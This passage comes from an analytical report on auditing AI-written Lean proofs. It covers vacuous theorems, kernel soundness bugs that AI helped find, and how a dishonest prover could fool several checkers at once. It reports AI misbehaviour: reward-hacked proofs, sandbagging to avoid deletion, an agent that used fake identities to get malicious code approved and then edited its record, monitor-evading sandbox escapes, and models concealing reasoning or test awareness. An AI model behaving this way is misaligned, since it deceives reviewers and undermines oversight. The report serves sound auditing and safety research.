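FormalSLT, a Lean library of statistical learning theory, had a subtler kind of vacuity in a theorem from the theory of confidence sequences. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines these as confidence intervals that remain valid together over an unlimited period, so a researcher can look at the data repeatedly without invalidating the result. The theorem concerns the steps X₀, X₁, X₂, … of a running sum. It is useful because the steps are random but average zero given the past.

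Mathematicians write Fₖ for the collection of events whose outcome is known at time k. The earlier version of the theorem required each Xₖ to have a finite average and to meet two further conditions:

- Xₖ is known at time k. For example, whether Xₖ is positive is an event in Fₖ.
- E[Xₖ | Fₖ] = 0, meaning that Xₖ has mean zero given everything known at time k.

By the definition of conditional mean, the second condition makes the contribution of Xₖ average out to zero over every event in Fₖ. The first condition allows the event "Xₖ is positive" to be one of those events. Let I equal 1 when Xₖ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then:

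E[Xₖ · I] = 0

The product Xₖ · I is never negative, since it equals Xₖ when Xₖ is positive and 0 otherwise. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of zero must be zero with probability 1, so the probability that Xₖ is positive is 0. The same argument with the event "Xₖ is negative" shows that the probability of a negative value is also 0, so each Xₖ is zero with probability 1.

Informally, the best estimate of a known number is the number itself, so if the estimate is zero, the number is zero.

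The theorem was true and its proof was valid, but it applied only to sums that always stay at zero, so any sensible bound on their size held automatically.

The repair changed one index, so that Xₖ becomes known at time k + 1 while its mean is still zero given what is known at time k. A fair coin toss between the two times, with value +1 or −1, meets both conditions without being zero. The derivation above now fails at its first step, because nobody knows at time k whether Xₖ will be positive. Another common convention makes Xₖ known at time k, with mean zero given what is known at time k − 1. Either convention works, but mixing them produces the faulty theorem.

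FormalSLT's introductory page, *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, displays badges for zero placeholders and the three standard axioms. Neither check can distinguish the faulty theorem from the corrected one. Qiu and colleagues found the case because a developer had titled the repair "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

A common safeguard is to prove that a theorem's hypotheses can all hold at once, which rules out hypotheses that contradict each other. Ilin's project includes such a proof for its 12 hypotheses, added at the suggestion of expert reviewers, with a known equilibrium as the example. The faulty FormalSLT theorem would also have passed this test, because variables that are always zero satisfy its conditions. To detect this kind of vacuity, the example has to be a case the theorem is meant to cover, such as the coin toss.

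### A different route to the same theorem

A formal proof need not follow the original paper's argument. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026) gives ordinary reasons for this: a different hypothesis may be easier to state in Lean, an implicit constant may need an explicit value, or the argument may work better as an induction.

*Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026), which concerns the long-run behavior of chemical reactions, lists where its Lean formalization departs from its written proofs. The written proof of Lemma 3.9 uses an estimate and a limiting argument that have no separate counterpart in the Lean files. The formal proof reaches the same conclusion by showing that a certain minimum behaves monotonically. Lean therefore supports the conclusion but does not check the estimate.

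If an estimate like this were false, the formal theorem would still be true. The paper would describe its main result as formally verified, and another mathematician might reuse the estimate in a new informal proof, believing that Lean had checked it. The mistake would be found only if someone formalized the new proof or examined the estimate. An author who wanted to plant a false lemma could place it beside a true theorem that can be proved without it.

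Publishing the history of a formalization can help reviewers find such mistakes. Ilin, for example, published every prompt and every saved version of the code.

### Claims that go beyond the theorem

An author can also leave the formal files sound and exaggerate what they establish.

Careful papers specify which parts have been formalized. *A Large Gap between Galerkin Errors with and without Mesh-Uniform Regularity* (2026), on numerical methods for a wave equation, notes in an appendix that its authors derived one result by hand from the formally proved theorem before it. *A Neural Score-Based Particle Method for the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau System* (2026) contains two theorems proved with help from Google's Gemini DeepThink, but reports a Lean verification only for the first. Describing either paper simply as "checked in Lean" would overstate what was verified.

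Leaving out a qualification does the same. Miller's project proves that weak solutions follow the paths of individual particles, but only over a short period and under further conditions. The period T must satisfy L·T² < 1, where L measures how sharply the force between particles can vary. Miller calls the result a "short-window" principle and leaves longer periods to future work. A summary that omitted "short-window" would describe a theorem that the project does not contain.

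The name of a famous problem can mislead. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow showed that they can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Some versions of the official problem allow such a force, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without one. Even a faithful Lean statement of the forced version could not settle which version a headline referred to.

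### How much a reviewer has to read

Except for flaws in the prose claims and in the paper's unchecked lemmas, every surviving flaw is in a part of the project that a program can identify. Each named item in a Lean project has a type and usually a value. For a theorem, the type is the statement and the value is the proof. For a definition, the value is the body, which gives the name its meaning.

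*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents Lean Compass, a tool based on this distinction. It starts from a chosen theorem and collects everything its statement mentions, then everything those definitions mention in their types and bodies, and continues until it finds nothing new. It never follows the proof of a theorem.

Skipping proofs is safe because a changed lemma or a badly chosen definition that appears only in the proof cannot change what the theorem means. It can only affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. But changing a definition used in the statement can change the theorem's meaning while every proof still works, as when `IsEven` had a 3 in place of the 2.

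In a Lean project on Brownian motion, a standard model of continuous random movement, the main theorem depends on 227 items outside Mathlib and Lean's own library. Lean Compass selected 14 of them for review. The other 213 matter only to the proof. The share it selects varies widely between theorems.

| Theorem | Project items before pruning | Items left to review |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem of the Brownian motion project | 227 | 14 |
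| Carleson's theorem, classical form | 1,963 | 5 |
| One form of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A result about a digital signature scheme | 9 | 8 |

The prime number theorem leaves only one item, the theorem itself, because its statement uses nothing outside the trusted libraries. Wick's theorem leaves 94 because its statement depends on many definitions that the project had to build.

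The selection does not check whether the 14 items are right. According to *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025), the project's own paper, there are always several ways to turn a mathematical concept into a Lean definition. The main theorem states that a constructed process is a Brownian motion, so a reviewer should look mainly for requirements missing from the definition of Brownian motion. If that definition did not require continuous paths, for example, the theorem would be considerably weaker.

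The method also depends on Mathlib and Lean's standard library being correct, since it leaves them out of the review. Even correct library definitions can mislead people who don't know their conventions, as the analytic functions did. In Mathlib, the logarithm of 0 is 0, so a bound on the logarithm of a concentration does not exclude a concentration of zero, although it would on paper. The formalization of the chemical reactions paper therefore states separately that concentrations are positive. A reviewer who copied the paper's formula into Lean symbol by symbol would have produced a weaker theorem. *Adversarial inputs* adds that a dishonest author could redefine something deep in the dependencies, where referees do not normally look, so reviewers also need to check that the libraries are genuine.

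Someone also has to choose the right theorems to start from. Miller's paper presents existence and uniqueness of solutions as one theorem, but the Lean project proves them as two. A reviewer who started only from the first might not see how the second states uniqueness. Yanahama and Sannai's guarantee covers a whole project only if the selected theorems include everything the project claims. Lean Compass always adds the project's axioms to the list, because a proof can rely on an axiom and the tool otherwise ignores proofs.

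The list of items a reviewer must check is often short, but not always. Qiu and colleagues used a similar method to extract this list for each of their 197 cases. For 195 of them, the median was 10 project items and the maximum was 425, but the other two had more than 4,700 each. Yanahama and Sannai measured how many items a reviewer can skip, not how much time this saves, and one difficult definition may take longer to check than a dozen easy ones. When the prover also writes the definitions, it largely determines how many there are and how hard they are to read.

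## Can the checking software itself be wrong?

Lean's checking software can accept false statements. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, its developers released fixes for eight faults that could make it do so. Most of these faults needed input constructed for the purpose, so they posed little risk to honest mathematicians, but a dishonest prover could construct such input.

Programmers call a fault of this kind a soundness bug. It usually shows up as a proof of `False`. Anything follows from a contradiction, so whoever can prove `False` can prove any theorem. A theorem proved this way could have a faithful statement, correct definitions and a clean axiom list, so a reviewer who checked all three would find nothing wrong.

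### Eight faults in a month

Lean's developers describe each fix in the release notes. The first two faults led to emergency releases, which The Lean Language Reference covers in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe the fixes for the other six.

| Release | Fault | Finder | Comparator | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel omitted a check on one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Unaffected | Not stated |
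| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel skipped part of a check on some recursively defined types | Ramana Kumar | Affected | nanoda lacked the fault, lean4lean shared it |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel failed to recognize some expressions as propositions | Not stated | Affected | Running nanoda as well gives protection |
| 4.33.0 | A name in a user's file could clash with one the kernel uses internally | Not stated | Unaffected | Not stated |
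| 4.33.0 | The system that controls what files can see of each other had a flaw | Not stated | Unaffected | Not stated |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A memory error could corrupt the kernel's data | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Not stated | nanoda lacked the fault |
| 4.33.1 | The kernel's answer to one query could depend on earlier queries | Selsam, with the same models | Not stated | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
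| 4.33.1 | The kernel let some ill-formed expressions pass one of its tests | Selsam, with the same models | Not stated | nanoda shared the fault, lean4lean probably did not |

The notes for 4.33.0 list one more change as a possible soundness issue. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described the three August faults again and added several defensive checks. One makes the kernel verify certain rules that it generates and previously accepted without checking.

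AI systems helped to find at least five of the eight faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a ninth problem that a model helped to find. This one was outside the kernel, and it made Lean show check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The second fault in the table came to light through a false result about a famous problem. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. The Collatz conjecture is that this always leads to 1. A post by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length from the Lean developers' account of what happened:

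- **About 21 July 2026:** nanoda, the main independent checker, receives a fix for a missing check that Jeremy Chen had reported.
- **25 July:** Ramana Kumar publishes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contains no placeholders. Lean's kernel accepts it, and so does a week-old version of nanoda.
- **28 July:** Kiran Gopinathan reduces the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reports the fault. The developers push a fix one hour later, and version 4.32.2 comes out the same day.

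Different people had written the two checkers in different programming languages, and the two faults were unrelated. The kernel lacked one check. The old version of nanoda made that check but lacked another, and the proof exploited both gaps.

Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda fault became public only days earlier, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that strong models had become able to find such faults. Either way, auditors need current versions of both checkers, because a model can still exploit a fixed fault in a checker that has not been updated.

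The false result was also unusually conspicuous, because a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture is bound to attract experts. Gopinathan isolated the fault within three days. A false technical lemma that few people care about might have gone unexamined for much longer.

### Why two checkers are not twice as hard to fool

The usual argument for a second checker is the one that the Hindustan Times gives: a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Under honest use this is a good argument. Suppose that one flawed proof in a thousand happened to trigger a fault in the first checker, and one in a thousand in the second. If the faults were unrelated, both checkers would wrongly accept about one flawed proof in a million. (These rates are invented, and the real ones are presumably much lower.)

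The calculation assumes that proofs are not chosen to exploit the checkers' faults. A dishonest author can download both checkers, try many proofs in private, and submit only one that passes both. The author needs just one false proof that both checkers accept, however rare such proofs are. The checkers do not have to share a fault, because one proof can contain material that exploits a different fault in each.

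A second checker still makes the author's task harder, because the author has to find two faults instead of one and exploit both in the same proof. The added difficulty depends on the author's skill at finding faults, which a record of honest use does not measure.

Sometimes one fault is enough to defeat two checkers, because two programmers who implement the same complicated rules can overlook the same case. When Selsam's models exposed the kernel's mistake about ill-formed expressions, nanoda turned out to contain it too.

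### Exported proofs and a crowd of checkers

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. Tactics work this way, so Lean could not easily forbid such programs. But they run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with it. According to the notes for 4.32.1, such programs already have cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

The remedy is to export the proof as data. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, Lean is designed to let users extract proof terms in a form that another program can verify without relying on Lean's higher-level code. That program reads a list of definitions, statements and proof terms and checks each one, without running any of the author's code.

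Exporting proofs protects against only some of the faults in the table. Of the five fixed by 10 August, three could not affect Comparator, which checks exported proofs. The other two, including the Collatz fault, persisted after export because the exported file still contained the false proof and the kernel that checked it had the same gap.

After the Collatz episode, the organization that develops Lean promised to invest in more independent checkers. The number of checkers was already growing. In February 2026 Joachim Breitner listed five on the Lean community's forum. By late November the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers against each other, had 36 entries, including programs written in COBOL and TeX. Some of the entries are variants of the same program.

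The Arena runs every entry on 97 invalid proofs, along with valid ones and borderline cases. In the November round, 27 entries accepted none of the invalid proofs and nine accepted at least one. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, although the six are written in five programming languages. Nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel each rejected all 97.

Lean4lean is a checker written in Lean itself, but its author ported much of it from the official kernel, and the Collatz fault came with the code. The Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is not really an independent implementation. Counting checkers therefore overstates the protection they give unless one also knows which checkers copied code from others.

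Running many checkers at least takes little computing time. By the Arena's standardized measure, the official kernel takes 34 minutes to check all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest entry takes about one.

### Searching for faults with AI

The August fixes came from a deliberate search by Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models to look for faults in Lean and reported what they found. An OpenAI agent later used the fault in which an answer depended on earlier queries to produce two different false proofs. Nanoda and a new checker by Breitner rejected both.

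False proofs like these remain useful after the fault is repaired. The developers added one from OpenAI's models to the kernel's tests so that a later change to the code can't reintroduce the fault unnoticed. The Arena asks for invalid proofs because they also help people writing new checkers.

A search like this cannot show that no faults remain. If strong models search for months and find nothing, auditors have good reason to think that models of that strength would not easily find a fault. A more capable prover, or one that spends much more computing time searching, might still find one and would have no reason to report it.

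The eight fixes are hard to interpret for the same reason. The kernel may have had only a handful of faults, most of which are now gone, or AI may have just become good enough to find them and will find more. The added defensive checks should still make some undiscovered faults harmless.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Tests cover only the invalid proofs that somebody has thought of. A mathematical proof about the checker could cover every possible input. To show that a checker never accepts a false theorem, such a proof needs two parts:

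1. **The program follows the rules.** If the checker accepts a file, every theorem in the file has a derivation under Lean's written rules of logic.
2. **The rules are consistent.** No derivation under those rules ends in `False`.

The first part would have exposed the faults in the kernel's code, where the program departed from the rules. The second part concerns the logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof in Lean from the three standard axioms cannot establish that a checker for the whole of Lean never accepts `False`.

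The proof can get around this by covering a checker that handles only part of Lean's logic, or by adding an assumption, such as the existence of certain very large infinite sets. Most mathematicians would accept the assumption. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that Lean's logic is only slightly stronger than the usual set-theoretic foundation of mathematics.

Con-leche is a checker written in Lean. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that con-leche and nanoda accepted the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and says that both checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. This cannot be true of nanoda, at least for the versions that accepted false proofs in July and August. For con-leche, a guarantee that strong has to rest on an extra assumption or a restricted logic, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

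Con-leche also declines to give a verdict on some files. In the Arena, it accepted no invalid proofs but declined three, and it declined six valid files, one of them a large library. Declining is safe because nobody will mistake it for approval, but it means con-leche hasn't checked those files.

Even with a proof about con-leche's source code, we would still have to trust the software that compiles and runs it. Con-leche is written in Lean, so it normally depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the code that manages memory while a program runs. The August memory fault was in that runtime. It didn't affect Nanoda because Nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't use Lean's runtime.

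Some checker must also have checked con-leche's correctness proof. This is less circular than it sounds, because the Arena uses an export of the con-leche project, presumably including that proof, as one of its valid test files, and 26 other entries accept it.

**Con-ron** is a Rust program that declines the same nine files as con-leche and takes a little over half as long to check Mathlib. It avoids Lean's runtime, but a proof about con-leche's code does not automatically apply to con-ron's. Someone would have to prove that con-ron's code follows Lean's rules, or that the two programs always give the same verdict. Even then, users would have to trust the Rust compiler and the hardware.

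Lean4lean is part of a longer effort to formalize Lean's rules, prove their main properties, and show that the checker implements them correctly. A complete proof would have uncovered the Collatz fault. Lean4lean had that fault in July 2026, so its verification cannot have covered the faulty code. Until it does, lean4lean provides only the assurance of a second implementation, which is weaker the more code it shares with the first.

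**Candle** applies the idea to HOL Light, a different proof assistant with a simpler logic. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle outputs is valid in that logic. The proof covers the machine code, so users need not trust a compiler. They still rely on HOL4's check of the proof, and on the hardware and operating system behaving as the developers modeled them. Candle does not check Lean proofs, but developers could take the same approach to build a checker for Lean.

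Each of these efforts also needs a formal description of the logic, and a person has to confirm that it is right. If the description left out a rule's side condition, a faulty checker could still satisfy it. This is misformalization again, but in one specification that many experts can study and every later proof relies on.

### Compared with a wrong definition

A prover gains more by exploiting a bug in the checker than by altering a definition. With a checker bug, it can "prove" the exact theorem the auditor asked for, even if the auditor wrote the statement and every definition under it. Altering a definition only helps a prover that has some influence over the definitions, and the prover must still find a real proof of the altered statement.

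The checker fault is much easier to deal with afterwards. A proof that exploits such a fault must contain whatever triggers it, and the exported file preserves the trigger. Anyone can run the file again and get the same result, and a checker without the fault will reject it. Gopinathan could show that something was wrong without understanding the Collatz conjecture, because a short proof of `False` is wrong whatever the original theorem was about.

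After updating a checker to fix a fault, auditors can re-run every proof they have accepted, and any that relied on the fault will fail. They can do this only if they have kept the exports. Until someone discovers the fault, every checker that shares it will go on accepting those proofs.

Adding checkers does not protect against a wrong definition. Every distribution satisfied Miller's first definition of a weak solution, but all of the Arena's 36 entries could accept a theorem built on it, and a formally verified checker would be correct to do so. Lean saves effort on line-by-line checking, and *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* proposes spending that effort on judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. Before that, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

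Repairs to definitions do not spread in the same way either. Miller's repair of the misread symbol did not correct the same mistake in Ilin's project, where someone had to find it separately.

According to the notes for 4.34.0, the three August faults needed deliberately constructed input, so a proof that used one would be hard to pass off as an accident. But a missing condition in a definition looks just like the mistakes that honest contributors to FormalConjectures have made hundreds of times, so an author who wanted to avoid suspicion would have good reason to put the flaw there.

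## Is there evidence that AI provers hide flaws on purpose?

AI provers have produced Lean proofs that passed an automated check without proving their theorems, but a habit picked up in training explains those cases at least as well as an attempt to deceive. Clearer evidence that AI systems can conceal what they do, and sometimes choose to, comes from outside mathematics.

### Four explanations

Suppose an AI-written formalization leaves a condition out of a definition, and the omission makes the theorem easy to prove. The system may have overlooked the condition. Training may have rewarded such omissions because they passed the check. Or the system may have noticed the omission and chosen not to fix it, expecting reviewers to miss it. The Lean file is identical in all three cases, so evidence about intent has to come from outside the file.

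Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is a different problem. A system asked to review the same file might report nothing wrong with a definition it could tell was faulty.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Honest error | Mistakes are about as common where reviewers look as where they don't, and many of them make the proof harder |
| Training-selected shortcut | The flaw becomes more common when training rewards passing a faulty check, and rarer after developers repair the check and retrain the model |
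| Concealed flaw | The system's reasoning or internal activity shows that it recognized the flaw, and it placed or worded the flaw to suit what reviewers would check |
| Sandbagging | The system does a task well in some conditions and worse when a good result would have consequences it prefers to avoid |

An experimenter could test for concealment by telling a prover that reviewers will read only the definitions, or only the lemmas, and checking whether the flaws move to the parts that reviewers won't read. Such a shift would not prove concealment, because an honest but hurried author also takes more care over the parts that somebody will read. The experimenter would still need evidence that the prover knew about the flaws.

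The most direct evidence of what a model knew is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes such reasoning from Google's model of that name. The model decided against hijacking a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." If it had gone ahead after writing that, the passage would have been strong evidence that it acted deliberately.

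### Proofs that compiled without proving their theorems

The best-documented shortcut in formal proving involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Under certain conditions, the part of Lean that reads a user's file failed to report an unfinished step. The prover's output then compiled, and a text search for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, found nothing, although the theorem depended on the axiom behind `sorry`.

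Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happened on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate competition. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the prover first with independent attempts at each whole proof, and then with a tree search that broke the theorem into smaller goals and spent more attempts on the branches whose earlier attempts had compiled. They ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and rejected those that relied on the placeholder.

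| Method | Attempts per problem | Compiled | Rejected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The last row is the audit of 44 proofs that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites. Without the audit, tree search would have seemed to solve 44 problems instead of 25.

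The search did not clearly favor the shortcut over genuine proofs. With 128 attempts, the audit rejected 44% of the compiled proofs from independent attempts and 43% of those from tree search. With 32 attempts, it rejected 31% and 41%, but of only 13 and 27 compiled proofs. Vamshi and Yang think the search introduced no new trick and could have just produced more of what the model already did.

The audit also covered two other provers and three other benchmarks, but it found compiled proofs that relied on the placeholder from only one model on one benchmark. On one set of 200 physics problems, DeepSeek's prover wrote code resembling the shortcut for only one problem, and none of it compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model didn't know enough formal physics to build the surrounding code. A prover's shortcuts may therefore become more widespread as its general ability improves.

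None of this shows that the model knew its proofs were incomplete. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a May 2025 discussion on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute pointed out that nobody there had seen the model's reasoning, in which the unfinished step might have looked legitimate. GasStationManager (2025), who started the discussion, blamed the way developers train provers.

GasStationManager later gave one of the faulty proofs to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without access to Lean. Both identified the unfinished line, which was part of an attempt to prove a standard inequality between averages. The flaw was visible to any reader and the inequality is true, which is not what one would expect from a system trying to mislead a careful reader, though the flaw did get past the checking program. The test doesn't show that the two models are good reviewers,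 since both also rejected a proof that Lean's checkers had accepted.

Rute proposed a straightforward fix, a standard tool that would check a proof's axioms and confirm that its theorem was still the one the prover had been asked to prove. Comparator now does both. *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark from the company Math Inc. that gives AI agents definitions and a theorem to prove, instructs its users to check all proofs with Comparator. According to its documentation, Comparator's guarantee holds only if the auditor has not already compiled the submitted file, because compiling it could have altered the auditor's copy of the statement. A rejection shows that a submission failed to prove the required theorem by permitted means, but not why it failed.

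### How training can do the work of intent

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many proofs, a checker accepts some of them, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the accepted ones. If a gap in the checker lets flawed proofs through, training reinforces those too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model finds a genuine proof of a hard theorem once in 10,000 attempts and a shortcut once in 1,000. In a million attempts, a checker that misses the shortcut accepts about 100 genuine proofs and 1,000 false ones. Ten of every eleven rewards go to the shortcut, so the model uses it more in the next round, even if it doesn't recognize the shortcut as cheating.

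The problem is worse when the theorem is impossible to prove, as some misformalized benchmark statements are, because then the model can earn rewards only by taking a shortcut. Models can also take drastic steps when no honest solution exists. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave one model an impossible hacking test, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

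A shortcut that the checker catches gets no reward, so the shortcuts that survive training are the ones it misses. This leaves the auditor with flaws in the same places a deceptive author would have put them. The same could happen with definitions. If a developer rewarded a model for formal statements that an AI reviewer approved, training would favor wrong statements that the reviewer overlooked.

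Whether a system hides flaws on purpose matters more when the audit changes. A shortcut selected in training to pass one checker will usually fail a different one, as DeepSeek's did when Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms. Auditors can therefore expect to catch many of these shortcuts with checks that weren't used in training. They can't rely on this against a system that conceals flaws knowingly, because it could learn about the new checks and choose flaws that pass them.

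GasStationManager proposed adding theorems that are known to be false to the training set. A "proof" of one of them would reveal a gap in the checker. Training encourages models to break the checker, but without such theorems, "when they do break the proof checker, we would not be notified." GasStationManager added in the same post that if developers discard every model that "proves" a false theorem, they may be left with models that recognize the traps.

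Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that penalizing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

Another risk is that a model penalized for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning may stop mentioning it but keep using it. This could happen without the model intending to conceal anything, but an investigator would lose the sentences that could settle the question of intent. According to thezvi, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors so that their written reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

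### What models can hide

To conceal a flaw in a proof, a model would have to plan it without revealing the plan. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

One of them is the need to write things down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

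In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

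These tests measure what a model can do when instructed. A prover that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning could presumably also detect that a definition is too weak without writing that down. So finding nothing suspicious in its written reasoning is weaker evidence that it concealed nothing than it would have been for an earlier model.

### What models have chosen to hide

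The strongest evidence that a model will conceal something without being told to comes from a hacking test that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it had real internet access. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

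Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes an agent that tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

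This was much more deliberate than taking a shortcut that happened to pass a check, because the agent studied its reviewers and changed the record after one person became suspicious. The setting also partly resembles formal mathematics, where Mathlib's users review each other's contributions. But the model was doing a hacking task with its cyber safeguards off, so its deception there doesn't establish how often it would deceive when asked for a proof.

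Models also differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports recent figures from the security company Gray Swan, which tracks how often models pursue a score instead of doing the task. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two of Anthropic's models at 4.1%. An auditor shouldn't apply a rate measured on one prover to another.

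The evidence on sandbagging is mixed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The results on research work are more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the work, but those refusals were visible.

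Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not GPT-5's, so the negative result is better supported for the Anthropic models than for GPT-5.

Researchers have more control when they create the sandbagging themselves. One common method is to train a model to perform badly unless its instructions contain a password, then test whether auditors without the password can recover its full ability. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* summarizes a study of this kind in which neither training the model not to refuse nor training it on tasks where it wasn't underperforming recovered its full ability. A model trained to sandbag may be easier to detect than one that learned to sandbag on its own, or harder to detect than one that explains its strategy in its written reasoning.

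### When the system knows it is being tested

A clean result in any of these tests is weaker evidence if the model recognized that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a model capable of deception may behave well during an evaluation and differently in use. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

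A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS cites AISI's results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Someone relying only on the models' remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic looked for a link between the two in Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioral audits, and an AI judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behavior better or worse. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about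 why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The two competing explanations are improved training and awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

For the same reason, a prover that behaves honestly on a benchmark may not do so on an open problem. Benchmarks have a recognizable format, so a model could reasonably infer that someone will check its answers closely.

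### Rare, or not yet found

No one has established that an AI system deliberately hid the flaw in any of the flawed proofs described so far. One reading is that deliberately hidden flaws are rare. A prover that can find a genuine proof gains nothing by planting a flaw in it, and some of the most thorough checks have found no such flaws. Vamshi and Yang, for example, examined every compiled proof by two provers and found no hidden placeholder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues more generally that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists the possibility that they are stronger than believed among its limitations.

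Alternatively, concealed flaws may exist that nobody has found, or that people have found and recorded as ordinary mistakes. The First Proof referees, for example, could tell that a citation was invented, but not whether the system knew this. Much AI-written work has also had no thorough review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that its researchers found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output they had checked, but estimates that checking all of it would take months.

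The absence of known cases is more reassuring if auditors are likely to recognize one. Suppose ten published AI-written proofs contain concealed flaws. If auditors had a 50% chance of exposing each one, the probability of exposing none would be about one in a thousand, so the absence of known cases would be good evidence that there are fewer than ten. If the chance were only 5%, they would expose none about 60% of the time. Auditors can't estimate this chance from the flaws they have already found, but they can estimate it by planting flaws and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

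## How well do reviewers find flaws, honest and planted?

In published tests, AI reviewers caught from less than a third to about 95% of the flaws, depending on the reviewer and the source of the flaws. None of these tests had a capable author study the reviewers and then hide a flaw from them in a large mathematical formalization.

A reviewer that rejects everything catches every flaw, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the reviewer flags.

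### Mistakes from real Lean projects

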